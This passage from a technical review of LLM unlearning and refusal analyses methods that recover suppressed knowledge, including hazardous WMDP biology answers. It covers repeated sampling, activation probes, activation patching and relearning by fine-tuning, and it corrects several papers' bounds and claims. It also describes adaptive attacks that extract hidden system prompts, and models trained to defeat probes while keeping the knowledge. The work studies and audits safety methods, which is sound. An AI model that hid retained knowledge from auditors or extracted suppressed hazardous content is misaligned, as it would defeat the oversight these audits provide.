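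A single direction does not fully explain refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and found clearly different directions for them, although adding any one made models refuse more in much the same way. After the safety direction was removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways and found that the training method changed both the refusal direction and the layers where it was strongest.

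### The knowledge behind a refusal

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that finding refusal in a few components doesn't establish that safety as a whole is a filter that leaves the knowledge alone. The experiments above also give little evidence about whether the refused answers are correct, because Arditi and colleagues used a classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe, and a dangerous-sounding reply can be wrong.

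Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions, which have known answers, both with and without the four options. They asked Llama each question ten times without the options to separate the questions it usually refused from those it never refused. With the options, Llama refused almost nothing and was about equally accurate on both groups. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters, so that direction seems to carry little information about the answer.

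The open-ended and multiple-choice forms of a question are two channels from the same weights. A refusal to the open-ended form may leak nothing about the answer, while the letter chosen in the multiple-choice form leaks a good deal. By the data-processing inequality, the weights must leak at least as much as the letter. This is good evidence that refusal training had concealed the answers in Llama. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because it refused only about 1% of the time, which left few questions to compare. Picking the right option is also easier than producing the answer unaided, so the result doesn't show how much either model could explain.

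### Sampling many answers

Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, but most tests of it check only one reply per question, generated with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Deployed services normally sample instead, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. An unlearned model may therefore pass a greedy test and still give the suppressed answer to someone who asks repeatedly.

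Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose a measure for this. Let $S_j$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the $j$-th sampled reply matches the true answer. Then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big],$$

the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies. To estimate it, they draw $n=200$ replies to each question. If the score is simply 0 or 1 and $c$ of the replies leak, the estimate is

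$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ replies that contain at least one leak. If 2 of 200 replies leak, for example, leak@1 is 1% and leak@100 is about 75%. The estimate is unbiased and less noisy than drawing a single group of $k$ replies. For graded scores, one repeats the calculation at every threshold and integrates the results.

The researchers used TOFU to test a model with 1 billion parameters on 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. A second model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. The table shows how often replies did so, and its last two columns give the results when replies were sampled from the full range of tokens. BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that prioritizes one of the two objectives, forgetting and retaining, over the other.

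| Model | Greedy reply | One sample | Best of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Retrained model | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% |

For NPO, replies leak about as often on average with sampling as with greedy decoding, because two opposite changes roughly offset each other. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that had leaked under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4%.

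Leakage depended heavily on top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. When top-p was low, 128 samples revealed little more than one did, even when other settings made the output more random.

The results on MUSE's news articles were similar. The score, which measured the overlap between the reply and a short true answer, rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128 for NPO, and from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. One question was about the price of a driving test. In the rare samples that gave the answer, the probability of the correct next token rose from 0.18 for the first digit to 0.86 by the end. Unlearning had made the model unlikely to start the answer, much as refusal training does, but had done less to stop it from finishing.

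On WMDP's biology questions, the model trained with RMU also leaked more as the researchers drew more samples, both in multiple-choice answers and in free-form replies. The NPO model scored 26%, close to chance, however many samples they drew. It often produced gibberish, and it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94% of the time when the researchers added that as a fifth option. Its flat score may therefore reflect damage to its ability to answer at all.

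### Leaking an answer or guessing it

The last row of the TOFU table makes these results harder to interpret. The retrained model was trained without data on the 20 authors, yet at least one of its 128 replies matched the true answer for 62.2% of the questions. Some of those matches may be errors by the judging model, but many are presumably lucky guesses, since an author's genre or gender has few plausible values. On the news articles, the retrained model also gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples when asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666.

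BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model at every number of samples reported. This test therefore gives no evidence that it retained more than a model that had never learned the facts, even though its score rose from under 10% to 55%. NPO and gradient difference leaked more than the retrained model, both with greedy decoding and with 128 samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim that almost all existing methods fail, which is too strong if the standard is the retrained model.

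Leak@k differs from vulnerability, which counts only the adversary's single best guess. If a model either refuses or answers correctly, as in the earlier 5% example, the adversary knows that any answer it gives is right. If it also gives wrong answers, the adversary has to work out which answer is right. For example, a model that picks one of four letters at random will give the right one at least once in 16 replies 99% of the time, but its replies carry no information about which letter is right, so the adversary's best guess is still right only 25% of the time.

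Leak@k does suit an adversary who can check each answer, such as someone trying a list of passwords. This is the adversary with several guesses from the discussion of gain functions, whose success should be compared with that of $k$ guesses made without the unlearned model. Taking the retrained model's 62.2% as that baseline gives a multiplicative g-leakage of about 0.51 bits before unlearning, 0.42 after gradient difference and 0.26 after NPO. This conversion is rough, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not make it. It gives −0.17 bits for BLUR-NPO, but true leakage cannot be negative because an adversary could always ignore the unlearned model and guess from the retrained one.

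The figures also imply that some facts leak often and others very rarely. If every TOFU question had NPO's average chance of leaking, 20.6% per sample, eight samples would expose 84% of the answers, but the reported figure is 47.6%.

### Training against the leaks

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called RULE. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then samples many replies to the questions in the forget set. RULE expands the forget set with the replies that still reveal an answer, then repeats the unlearning. For TOFU, the researchers drew 20 replies to each forget question in each of three rounds, and added good replies to the retain set in a similar way. RULE suppresses the paraphrases the model produces as well as the one fixed wording of each answer that standard unlearning suppresses.

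Combined with gradient difference, RULE cut leak@128 on TOFU to 4.1%, and the model did slightly better on the retain set than it had before unlearning. But the researchers trained and tested RULE on the same 400 questions, and the same judging model chose the replies to suppress and scored the result. On the news articles, where the test questions differed from the training questions, RULE lowered the score with 128 samples from 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the model it started from, to 0.68. The score on retained knowledge also fell, from 0.24 to 0.20. Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE an initial step in their ICML 2026 abstract.

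A score of 4.1% is also far below the retrained model's 62.2%. This may be harmless if the RULE model declines to answer or changes the subject. But if it gives plausible answers and systematically leaves out the true one, the omission can leak information, as with the model that always picks the false year. Leak@k can't distinguish these cases because it scores only how close the replies are to the truth.

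### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin measured leakage directly in bits and compared it with the number of queries an attack needed. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families. The attacker saw either the reply alone or the reply plus token probabilities, the model's visible reasoning, or both.

The three tasks were extracting a hidden system prompt, obtaining a harmful reply, and what the paper calls "relearning", which involves no retraining despite its name. For relearning, the researchers made the model unlearn articles from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, and then tried to recover each one by querying the model, starting from the article's title. An attempt succeeded if the recovered text was at least 0.80 similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap.

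To estimate mutual information, they trained a network to distinguish real pairs of an observed signal and a success label from mismatched pairs. They used three formulas, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, each designed to give a lower bound. They kept the highest of the three estimates and described it as conservative, but the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

They plotted the number of queries an attack needed against the estimated bits leaked per query, both on logarithmic scales. For attacks that adjusted each query to earlier replies, the fitted slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. Attacks with prompts prepared in advance did not show this pattern, and their slopes lay between −0.32 and 0.26. Adaptive attacks typically needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only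 the reply, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the full reasoning.

The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, although its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of DeepSeek-R1's tasks. With so many tests, one value that low is unsurprising. A more serious problem is that the estimates don't measure how many bits of a suppressed fact the model gave away. In the harmful-reply task, a classifier computes the success label from the reply, which the attacker sees in all four settings. The reply therefore already determines the label, and showing the attacker more cannot increase the mutual information. The higher estimates probably mean that the extra signals made success easier for the trained network to predict, which is closer to V-information.

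### Does the lower bound on queries hold?

Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem. If a query leaks at most $I$ bits about a secret $T$, they write, then any attacker who wants an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. This cannot be right in general. Suppose the secret is a fair yes-or-no bit and the model simply states it. One reply leaks 1 bit and leaves no chance of error. But for an error of one in eight the formula demands three queries, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero it demands infinitely many.

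The formula also fails when the leak is partial. Suppose a model states the bit in 5% of its replies and refuses in the rest, so each reply leaks 0.05 bits. An attacker needs 77 queries to bring the error down to 1%, but the formula requires 133. 77 are enough because the chance that all the replies are refusals is just under 2%, and even then the attacker guesses correctly half the time. A company that used the formula to set a limit on queries would overestimate its safety.

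The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, replacing the entropy of the secret with a term that grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For a yes-or-no secret, with $h$ defined as before, the inequality gives

$$N \ge \frac{H(T)-h(\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

This lower bound is one query in the first example and 19 in the second. It holds in both cases, but it is well below the 77 queries the second actually takes.

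When an attacker adapts, $I$ in the corrected formula must be the largest leakage under any beliefs the attacker might come to hold, which is the channel's Shannon capacity. For example, if a 10-bit password protects a 512-bit message, ten queries can each reveal one bit of the password, and an eleventh that includes the password reveals the message. Before the attack begins, no single query leaks more than 1 bit on average, because a guessed password is almost certainly wrong. Yet the eleven queries together reveal 522 bits.

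With that change, the paper's separate bound for secrets with $K$ equally likely values, $((1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1)/I$, is correct. It suits long texts, such as an unlearned article, better than a yes-or-no label. The paper's upper bound also holds for a yes-or-no secret with equally likely answers, if replies are independent given the secret and no single reply is overwhelming evidence. An attacker who keeps querying until the evidence is strong enough then needs at most about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries on average. The paper treats this number as the minimum, which is wrong because the matching lower bound fails.

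The measured slopes don't depend on the theorem, so they remain evidence that, for these attacks and models, the number of queries needed fell roughly in proportion as the estimated leakage rose. Every adaptive attack needed more queries than the formula's minimum, but this doesn't show that the formula is correct, because a better attack could need fewer than that.

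## How much suppressed knowledge remains in a model's internal activations?

A model computes its replies from its activations, so by the data-processing inequality its activations leak at least as much about a suppressed answer as its replies do. Researchers usually measure how much more by training a probe, a small predictor that tries to recover the answer from an activation. Li and colleagues' probes scored only slightly above chance after RMU. Later studies disagree about how much knowledge RMU leaves behind, partly because they test for different information.

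### What should a probe be compared with?

A probe may learn its task from its training examples instead of detecting what the model knows. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to separate questions about TOFU's forgotten authors from questions about its other authors, and the probe classifies 95% of new questions correctly. If the new questions concern the same authors, the probe may have memorised which names belong to which group. Any model's activations will represent the names because they are in the prompt, so the probe could do just as well on a model that was never trained on data about these authors.

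Random labels can test for this. The auditor tosses a coin for each author, labels all the questions about that author accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe. If this probe also scores 95% on new questions, the first result showed only that the probe can recognise names. The test questions have to be new for both probes, because a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels.

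A retrained model provides a more direct control. The same probe, trained on that model's activations, measures how much an attacker can get from the prompt, general knowledge and the probe's own training data, so its score can serve as the prior. If the probe recovers 40% of the answers from an unlearned model and 30% from the retrained one, the evidence for retained knowledge is the increase from 30% to 40%, which is $\log_2(40/30) \approx 0.42$ bits of min-entropy leakage.

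The control must also match the material under test. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained probes. It subtracts the activation for an anonymised version of each question from the activation for the original, then measures how widely these differences scatter. In ten open models, the differences clustered tightly for 96 questions about Harry Potter and scattered for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors. Peleg and colleagues attribute the scatter to ignorance. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one series of books, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, so some of the scatter may come from the variety of subjects. Asking the TOFU questions before and after fine-tuning a model on them would be a fairer comparison.

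### Information that two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. Their secret, $Y$, is whether a text belongs to the forget set. $B$ is the text's activation in the base model, before unlearning, and $U$ is its activation in the unlearned model. Partial information decomposition splits what $B$ and $U$ together reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

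- Redundant information, $I_\cap$, is available from either activation.
- Information unique to the base model, $I^B_{\text{uniq}}$, is available only from $B$.
- Information unique to the unlearned model, $I^U_{\text{uniq}}$, is available only from $U$.
- Synergistic information, $I_{\text{syn}}$, is available only to someone who has both. For example, $B$ might hold a random sign $a$ and $U$ the product of $a$ and the secret.

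The parts must satisfy

$$I(Y;B) = I^B_{\text{uniq}} + I_\cap, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^U_{\text{uniq}} + I_\cap,$$

and all four must add up to $I(Y;B,U)$. Goel and colleagues call $I_\cap$ "residual knowledge" and $I^B_{\text{uniq}}$ "unlearned knowledge".

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the method defines one part separately. It trains two logistic-regression probes together, one on each model's final-layer activations. Training rewards both probes for predicting $Y$ and penalises them for giving different probabilities for the same text. The redundant information is the entropy of $Y$ minus the two probes' average loss, and the unique information follows by subtraction.

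Better probes might find more knowledge, so the estimate of residual knowledge is a lower bound. Goel and colleagues rightly treat a high value as a warning. They also suggest that a value near zero might certify unlearning, but a low lower bound cannot rule out knowledge that the probes missed.

The table gives their TOFU results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of the retrained model, with 1 as the best score. The last column was calculated for this report.

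| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | not given |

RMU leaves the least residual knowledge of the unlearning methods, and the retrained control scores almost zero, as expected. For Llama, the methods rank in almost the same order on forget quality as on residual knowledge, although Goel and colleagues argue that forget quality gives a false sense of privacy. The two measures differ more for Gemma, where RMU has the lowest residual knowledge but a forget quality of only 0.56.

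Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the base model and so should be the same in every row. Instead, the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and it also rises from 0.57 to 0.85 for Gemma and from 0.70 to 0.93 for Qwen. Random error in training the probes would make the sums vary, but it would not make them rise as residual knowledge falls. At least one of the two columns must therefore be wrong for most of the methods. The ranking of methods may still be right, since both columns put gradient ascent last and RMU first, but the figures are not reliable as amounts in bits.

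A second problem is that Goel and colleagues link a probe's errors to leakage using the simplified version of Fano's inequality. This version doesn't help with a yes-or-no secret, because its lower limit on the probe's error is never above zero. The full version does support their argument. For example, if the two labels are equally common and a probe is wrong 10% of the time, the activations leak at least 0.53 bits.

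It is also unclear what the base model's information about forget-set membership consists of. A TOFU base model learns all the authors in the same fine-tuning, and nothing in that training marks the ones later chosen for removal. Yet in the paper's worked examples, the probe on the base model gives a question about a retained author a 9% chance of belonging to the forget set, and questions about two forgotten authors more than 90%. The probe may have learned the authors' names, but the retrained model's activations represent those names too, so a probe that relied on them should have found far more than 0.002 bits there. The random-label control would help explain this.

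Attackers could undo the unlearning more easily when a model had more residual knowledge. For recovery by fine-tuning on a few harmless examples, the reported correlations with residual knowledge are 0.60 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, compared with 0.41, 0.39 and 0.51 for a standard membership test. These numbers are correlations according to the table's caption but regression coefficients according to the text. A regression coefficient depends on the scale of the measure, so if the text is right, the larger numbers don't show that residual knowledge is more closely related to recovery than the membership test is.

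Goel and colleagues also propose that the deployed model decline a question if both probes confidently assign it to the forget set. On Llama after RMU, this safeguard raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But a model that declines those questions and answers others reveals which texts were in the forget set, which is the information whose leakage the audit measures.

### Can the output layer hide what the activations hold?

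*Do LLMs Really Forget?* studies a different secret, the content of the answer. Its theorem concerns the final step described earlier, $V = WR + b$, in which the output layer turns an activation $R$ into a score for each token. Moving $R$ along a direction $v$ changes the scores by a multiple of $Wv$. If every score changes by the same amount, the output probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The paper calls $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if the entries of $Wv$ all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a common value.

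Let $S$ be the answer's meaning. The paper writes the activation as

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi,$$

where $r_0$ is the average activation, $\mu_S$ is the average displacement along $v$ for answer $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is the variation in all other directions. The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $S$ and the context $C$, which is the prompt plus the reply so far. If $Z$ is the next token, then

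$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N$ is entropy power, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. The first bound depends on the layers that produce $R$, and the second on the output layer. A developer could therefore eliminate the leakage in the output by reducing $\varepsilon$ to zero, without changing the information in the activations.

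The theorem proves less than this suggests. A year or a choice among four options has a finite number of possible values, so its entropy power is zero and the first bound guarantees only that leakage is at least zero. The independence assumption also fails, because a model computes $R$ from the context without adding noise, so nothing in $R$ can vary independently of the context. Once the context is fixed, the next token depends only on random sampling, so $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero even for a model that states the answer openly. The last two objections would not apply if the answer varied between versions of the world, as in Deeb and Roger's definition, and the randomness of training supplied the noise, but the paper analyses one trained model.

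Its conclusion is still right, as a simple example proves. Let the activation be $(s, n)$, where $s$ is a secret sign and $n$ is unrelated, and let the output layer give $s$ a weight of zero. The activation then leaks 1 bit, while the output leaks nothing. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues confirmed this experimentally for classifiers. By fine-tuning only the final classifying layer, they made accuracy negligible on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set.

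### Probes that write out the answer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* looks for suppressed answers in real models by training a new output layer for each layer of the unlearned model. Each new output layer starts as a copy of the model's own and learns to produce the right answers from its assigned layer's activations, using 80% of the forget set's questions. It then writes answers to the other 20%.

One of the news questions is about the year the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. The model answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but in both cases a probe at layer 28 produced 2005.

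The overall results point the same way:

- On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the model's own replies revealed for almost all the methods.
- On MUSE's news articles, the models reproduced almost none of the text, yet probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it.
- On WMDP's biology questions, rewritten without options, a language model graded how much each answer gave away. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored close to nothing in their replies, while the probes still recovered substantial content.

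On the biology questions, RMU had the lowest accuracy in the multiple-choice test, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But RMU leaked more than either when probes wrote out the answers.

These experiments compare the unlearned models with the original model but not with one that never learned the material. This is a serious gap because the probes are large. An output layer has one weight for each pair of token and activation coordinate, or roughly 260 million weights for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used on TOFU. A random split of the TOFU questions also puts most authors in both the training and the test questions, so a probe may learn an author's genre from one question and use it to answer another. Even the retrained model in the *Leak@k* experiments got some TOFU questions right. Some of what the probes recovered may be guesswork or new learning, though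 these explanations are less plausible for exact strings such as long passages of news text.

### Swapping activations between models

An auditor can avoid training a probe by using the original model as the reader. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, run the original model on a question and its answer, replace its activations at one layer with another model's, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. They do this first with activations from the retrained model and then with activations from the unlearned one. If the falls at a given layer are $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$, the share of the knowledge erased there is

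$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the retrained model's activations lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model makes a bigger difference.

In tests on models of 1 billion parameters, the score was close to the share of the forget set that a model had never seen, at 0.153 for 10% and 0.496 for 50%. Lee and colleagues also compared 20 measures on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model of each kind, their score ranked the pair correctly 97.1% of the time, more often than any other measure. However, the score depends on what the original model's later layers can decode. If unlearning moved the knowledge into a form that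 those layers cannot use, the score would count it as erased. The method also needs a retrained model, which is rarely available outside benchmarks like TOFU.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, go in the other direction and insert parts of the original model's activations into the unlearned one. They worked with image classifiers that had unlearned one of ten classes, such as birds. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a few features from a large set, identified the features most specific to that class. The researchers then changed each of these features to

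$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + 10\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}})$$

and let the unlearned model's remaining layers finish the computation. For eight of the 12 methods, this brought accuracy on birds above 80% in at least one of the three layers tested. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it.

One of those eight methods was retraining the model without any bird images, and the test "restored" even this model from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned about birds in its earlier pretraining, which is probably part of the explanation. But the inserted features come from a model that could recognise birds, and the formula exaggerates them tenfold, so the test supplies some of the missing information. Because this control is restored as fully as the unlearned models, we can't conclude from restoration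 that unlearning left any knowledge behind.

A failure to restore is also ambiguous. EU-K, a method that resets some of the layers, stayed at 0%. That could mean the bird features are gone, or only that the reset layers no longer turn them into the right label.

### Why do studies disagree about RMU?

Two other studies add to the conflicting evidence on RMU. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones. The method records a model's activation at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question. Using questions the model answers correctly, it computes the average difference between the right option's activation and those of the wrong options. For a new question, it picks the option whose activation lies furthest in the direction of that average difference.

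To exclude lucky guesses, Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers correctly under every rotation of the options. With four options, random guessing would succeed about one time in 256. When eight models were prompted to give wrong answers, the method still identified the right option for 70% to 87% of known questions, compared with 28% to 40% of unknown ones. After RMU, the method's success rate on Gemma-2-9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known. If that 35% is used as the prior, the min-entropy leakage fell from 1.28 bits to 0.16, a conversion that Dingeto does not make. The confidence interval for the 39% extends up to 49%, which would be 0.49 bits.

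Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, reach the opposite conclusion with a measure called J-Access. They ask questions that point to a TOFU author the model was meant to forget, without giving the name, and keep the questions where the model does not produce it. They then estimate which tokens the middle-layer activations would favour if passed on to the output, and check whether any part of the name is among the top ten. The retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. The median score was 0.69 across all 398 unlearned models, 0.88 for those unlearned with RMU and 0.00 for those unlearned with NPO.

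| Study | Secret | Attacker | Result for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Whether a text is in the forget set | Linear probes on the final layer | Least residual knowledge of five methods |
| *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | The content of a biology answer | A trained output layer at each layer | Leaks more than NPO and SimNPO |
| Dingeto | Which of four options is right | One direction in the activations | Close to the level for unknown questions |
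| Song and colleagues | A forgotten author's name | Top ten tokens from the middle layers | Close to the original model |

These results can all be correct, because a model can leak one secret without leaking another. Suppose a model retains the forget set exactly as well as everything else it learned. Its activations might leak the full 2 bits of a four-choice answer while containing no sign that the text was ever in a forget set. Now suppose that unlearning replaces every forget-set activation with the same meaningless vector. The activations then leak nothing about the answer but 1 bit about membership, because the vector identifies forget-set text. RMU pushes activations towards a fixed direction, which resembles the second case, so its low membership leakage in Goel and colleagues' audit is surprising. Their probes read only the final layer, so they may miss a sign that is clear at the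 layer RMU changes.

The gain functions differ too. Dingeto's attacker gains only by choosing the right option, whereas the grader in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives partial credit for an answer that reveals some of the hazardous content. An activation that no longer identifies the right option could still help a trained decoder write something useful about the subject. A leakage figure for RMU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which secret, gain function and attacker were used.

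The settings also matter. Song and colleagues found some RMU models with an Unlearning Depth Score of 0.99 and a J-Access of 0.05, and others with an Unlearning Depth Score of 0.17 and a J-Access of 0.59. After fine-tuning on some of the forgotten authors, the first group recovered none of the held-out answers about other authors, while the second recovered 69.5%. Even a probe score near the baseline may not last. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that an RMU version of Zephyr-7B that had scored near chance regained 28 percentage points of accuracy after a little further training.

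### Training a model against the probe

If probes can find suppressed knowledge, a developer might train the model until they fail. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a method for this called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\mathcal{L}_r - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_p,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the average loss of the best probes on four chosen layers. The minus sign rewards the model for making those probes fail, and the probes keep adapting as the model changes.

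The table shows how much the models' own replies revealed before and after 75 steps of further training on part of the forget set. Lower scores are better. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist such training.

| Method | TOFU answers: before | After | News text: before | After | News facts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
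| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 | – | – | – | – |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

On the news articles, PARS resists further training best, but on TOFU it only ties with NPO. The paper overstates its results. It claims that PARS recovers 61% less news text and 19% fewer news facts than SAM after further training, but the figures in its table work out to about 35% and 10%. It also claims "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, where PARS scores 13.0. Finally, it claims an 82.7% cut in the score for the best of 64 sampled replies, but that score falls from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13%.

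PARS may also expose the forget set through its score on a membership test, which is based on how improbable a text's least likely tokens are. The original TOFU model scores −1.8, the other unlearned models score between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scores −104.6. The paper treats this as a success, but without a retrained model for comparison, such an extreme score could equally be the kind of overshoot that MUSE penalises.

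Song and colleagues found more reason for caution when they added a penalty on J-Access to an unlearning method and trained three models at each of three penalty strengths. The models learned to score lower on J-Access while keeping the knowledge. The strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the Unlearning Depth Score barely moved, from 0.75 to 0.76, and the share of suppressed answers that returned after further training rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

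PARS may have done better on the news articles because its probes adapt during training, which makes them harder to defeat. But once a developer has trained a model against a probe, a low score on that probe is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, so an auditor needs a test that was not used in the training. Dingeto trained a model to defeat the option-recognition method. The method's success rate fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained the right trigger.

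## How much suppressed knowledge does further training bring back?

A model's weights can hold facts that its layers no longer use, and these facts are missing from its activations, which contain only what the layers compute for a particular prompt. Suppose one layer produces a signal meaning "World Health Organization", and a later layer responds by adding its founding year, 1948. If unlearning scrambles the signal, the later layer never adds the year, so a probe will not find it in any activation. The weights that supply the year may be unchanged, and a little training that repairs the signal would bring the year back.

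This may be what happens with RMU. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions by converting the activations after each layer directly into scores for the letters A to D. This method reached only 31.8% accuracy at the best layer, whereas the model answered 62.4% of the questions correctly after a little further training. Further training can therefore reveal knowledge that this way of reading activations misses, but it is a fair test only if the training data do not teach the model the answers.

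### Training on some facts and testing on others

Some researchers count how many steps or examples a model needs to relearn suppressed material, and treat fast relearning as a sign of concealment. Deeb and Roger object that this has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how fast a model that had really lost the knowledge would learn it. Their own test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows, none of which would help anyone guess another.
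2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Train the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If training a model on the king's date makes it give Pac-Man's again, Pac-Man's must still have been in the weights. The attack can work because unlearning may have taught the model a general habit, such as avoiding the right year, and training the model out of it on T can stop it on V too.

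The score is the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

Training the original model in the same way controls for any benefit from practising the question format. But even a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 65%, guessing gives a rate of 25/65, or 38%, and a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model had regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

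Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU contributes groups of academic subjects that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped contains the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions that remained, out of 3,260, after they filtered out skills and near-duplicates.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning.

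They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then trained and tested with four-choice questions, using 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They limited the strength of the unlearning so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

For the three datasets that the model had learned in pretraining, its main training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On Years, RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25% still left accuracy on V high after training on T.

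For birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rates for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers were below 35%. As a control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. This may be slightly above 25% because it is the best score from several training settings and stages, as measured on V itself. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of them would get.

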